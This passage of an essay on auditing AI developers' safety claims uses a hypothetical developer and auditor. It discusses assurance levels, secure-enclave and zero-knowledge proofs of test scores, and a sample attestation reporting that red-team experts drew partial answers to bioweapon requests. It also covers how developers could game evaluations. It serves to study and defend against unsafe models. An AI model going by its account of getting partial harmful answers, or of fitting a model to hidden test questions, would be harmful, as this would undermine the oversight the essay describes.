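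| Level | What Tarn might see | How long it might take | What Tarn might rule out | Could Tarn do it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The red-team report, one version of the assistant, written answers | Weeks | Bad reasoning and obvious errors about that version | Yes |
| AAL-2 | Also raw transcripts, staff interviews and Calder's other products | Months | Many honest mistakes, and gaps between products | Partly, as a near-term goal |
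| AAL-3 | Also training and monitoring systems, with Tarn choosing what to inspect | A year or more, with continuous checks | Many deliberate omissions | No |
| AAL-4 | Also independent proof of what Calder's computers are running | Permanent | Any deception large enough to matter | No |

The scale would have helped with some of the cases above. A reader who saw AAL-1 on a statement about Calder's public assistant would know not to apply the statement to Calder's contractors. The scale would also make it harder for a developer to present three weeks of reading as a full investigation.

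But nobody has tested how many more faults auditors catch at a higher level. Greater access should help, but Huawei's inspectors had its source code for years before they reported how bad it was. The top level also addresses deception, and Anthropic deceived nobody about its contractor platforms or its reward code. Its own staff had more access than any auditor is likely to get, and they missed one of these faults for eleven months. An auditor at AAL-4 might correctly conclude that Calder was honest and still be wrong about its safeguards.

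Readers could also misunderstand the assurance level. It describes how much confidence the auditor's work justifies in the conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. An auditor could conclude in an AAL-3 report that Calder's safeguards are terrible, but "AAL-3" on a website would look like a high safety rating. Calder should not be allowed to print the level without the conclusion.

A developer could test the scale by planting errors. With its board's permission, it could insert twenty known mistakes into a copy of its safety evidence, such as a missing attacker or a filter that is off for one type of account, and count how many each team found. If an AAL-1 team found six and an AAL-2 team found fourteen, readers would have rough values of 0.3 and 0.7 for *d*, the chance that an attester objects to a false claim. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a favourable statement should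 raise the hospital manager's confidence from 0.70 to 0.76 at the first level and to 0.88 at the second. The planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones, so these values would probably be too high.

### Tests inside a sealed chip

Some checks could let Calder and Tarn show each other less. Calder doesn't want Tarn to copy its model, and Tarn doesn't want Calder to see its test questions, since Calder could train the assistant to refuse exactly those. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, can keep both the model and the questions private.

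Calder encrypts its model and Tarn encrypts its questions and scoring program. The chip loads all of this into memory that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. It then calculates a fingerprint of what it has loaded, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model or the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Calder and Tarn check the fingerprint and release the keys to their encrypted files. The chip runs the test and lets out only the signed score. (Engineers call this signed record an "attestation" as well, though no third party has judged anything.)

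Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype for such audits in 2025 and ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. In benchmarks, the confidential mode of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, slowed typical language-model queries by less than a tenth. Adapting a developer's whole system, with its filters and tools, would probably take far more effort than running the chip.

The seal is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data on its way to a computer's memory and extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. Calder would normally own the machine that runs the test, so Tarn should insist on one that somebody else owns and guards.

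### Proofs without the evidence

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Calder first publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits Calder to that model without revealing the model itself. After the test, Calder produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

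The calculation still takes a long time. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) in under 15 minutes. If Calder's experts tried one message every two minutes, they would send 14,400 in their 480 hours. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 3,600 hours, or 150 days on one machine. The leading models are probably many times larger. Calder could prove a random sample of the messages in less time, but readers would then need some assurance that the sample was random.

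Either method can prove that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test. This would prevent Calder from inventing a score, or from testing one model and fingerprinting another. But the proof would be just as valid if the fifty requests came from a school biology textbook. The hospital can't determine by calculation whether the requests cover the hard steps in making a weapon, or whether forty hours is long enough. Tarn's biologists have to judge that, and readers have to trust their judgment.

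These methods also can't show that a result applies where people use the model. A proof from Calder's test server would not reveal that the filter was off for hospitals. A simpler use of the same technology may be more valuable here. If the chips that serve the hospital signed a fingerprint of the model and filters they were running, the hospital's computer could compare it with the one in Tarn's statement. This would take much less computation than proving 14,400 messages, and it would catch a change of settings almost immediately.

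### A model attestation for Calder

Suppose Calder agrees to a retest and replaces its claim that the safeguards "withstand expert attackers" with a plain statement of its results. Tarn's page could then read as follows.

> Tarn's opinion on Calder's red-team results, 16 November 2026
>
> In our opinion, Calder's statement of 9 November presents its test results fairly, in all material respects. One of twelve experts got partial answers to six of fifty harmful requests about biological weapons, in the thirty-third of forty hours. Calder then changed its safeguards. Three new experts, whom we chose, attacked the changed version for forty hours each and got no useful answers. We do not conclude that the safeguards will stop every expert, since someone with more time or a different method might succeed. An outside body published the criteria for such statements before the test began. Under those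 criteria, a partial answer is useful if it would save a trained biologist work. We give reasonable assurance on these results, at AI Assurance Level 1. We copied the transcripts from Calder's servers ourselves, and our biologists rescored 120 of the original 600 results, chosen at random. We confirmed the number of attackers with the experts and against Calder's payment records. We relied on Calder for one important fact, that it had not trained the assistant on the fifty requests. We interviewed eight engineers and searched a sample of the training data, and found nothing to contradict this. If Calder did train the assistant on those requests, the results make the safeguards look stronger than they are. This opinion covers version 4.2 of the assistant on Calder's website and in its hospital product, with all filters on. It does not cover other versions, Calder's contractors or its internal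 use. It expires on 16 February 2027, or sooner if Calder changes the model or a filter, or if anyone publishes an attack that works. We test the filters daily from ordinary accounts, and our website shows whether this opinion is still in force. Calder removed two passages from this page, both about how the successful attack worked. We agree with the removals, and neither passage would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. Calder refused none of our requests, did not choose whom we interviewed and could not have stopped publication. A common fund paid our fee, and nobody on our team owns shares in Calder or its competitors.

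Tarn puts the six partial answers in the same paragraph as its opinion so that Calder can't easily quote the opinion without them. The page also gives the hospital manager a question to ask Calder before signing a contract, namely whether the hospital would get version 4.2 with every filter on. An attacker would learn from the page that one expert partly succeeded, but nothing about how.

Most of this is possible now, except the paragraph about criteria, because no outside body has published criteria that are detailed enough. Until one does, Tarn could publish its own before the test begins and replace that paragraph with a link to them. Then Calder at least couldn't decide, after seeing the results, that partial answers don't count.
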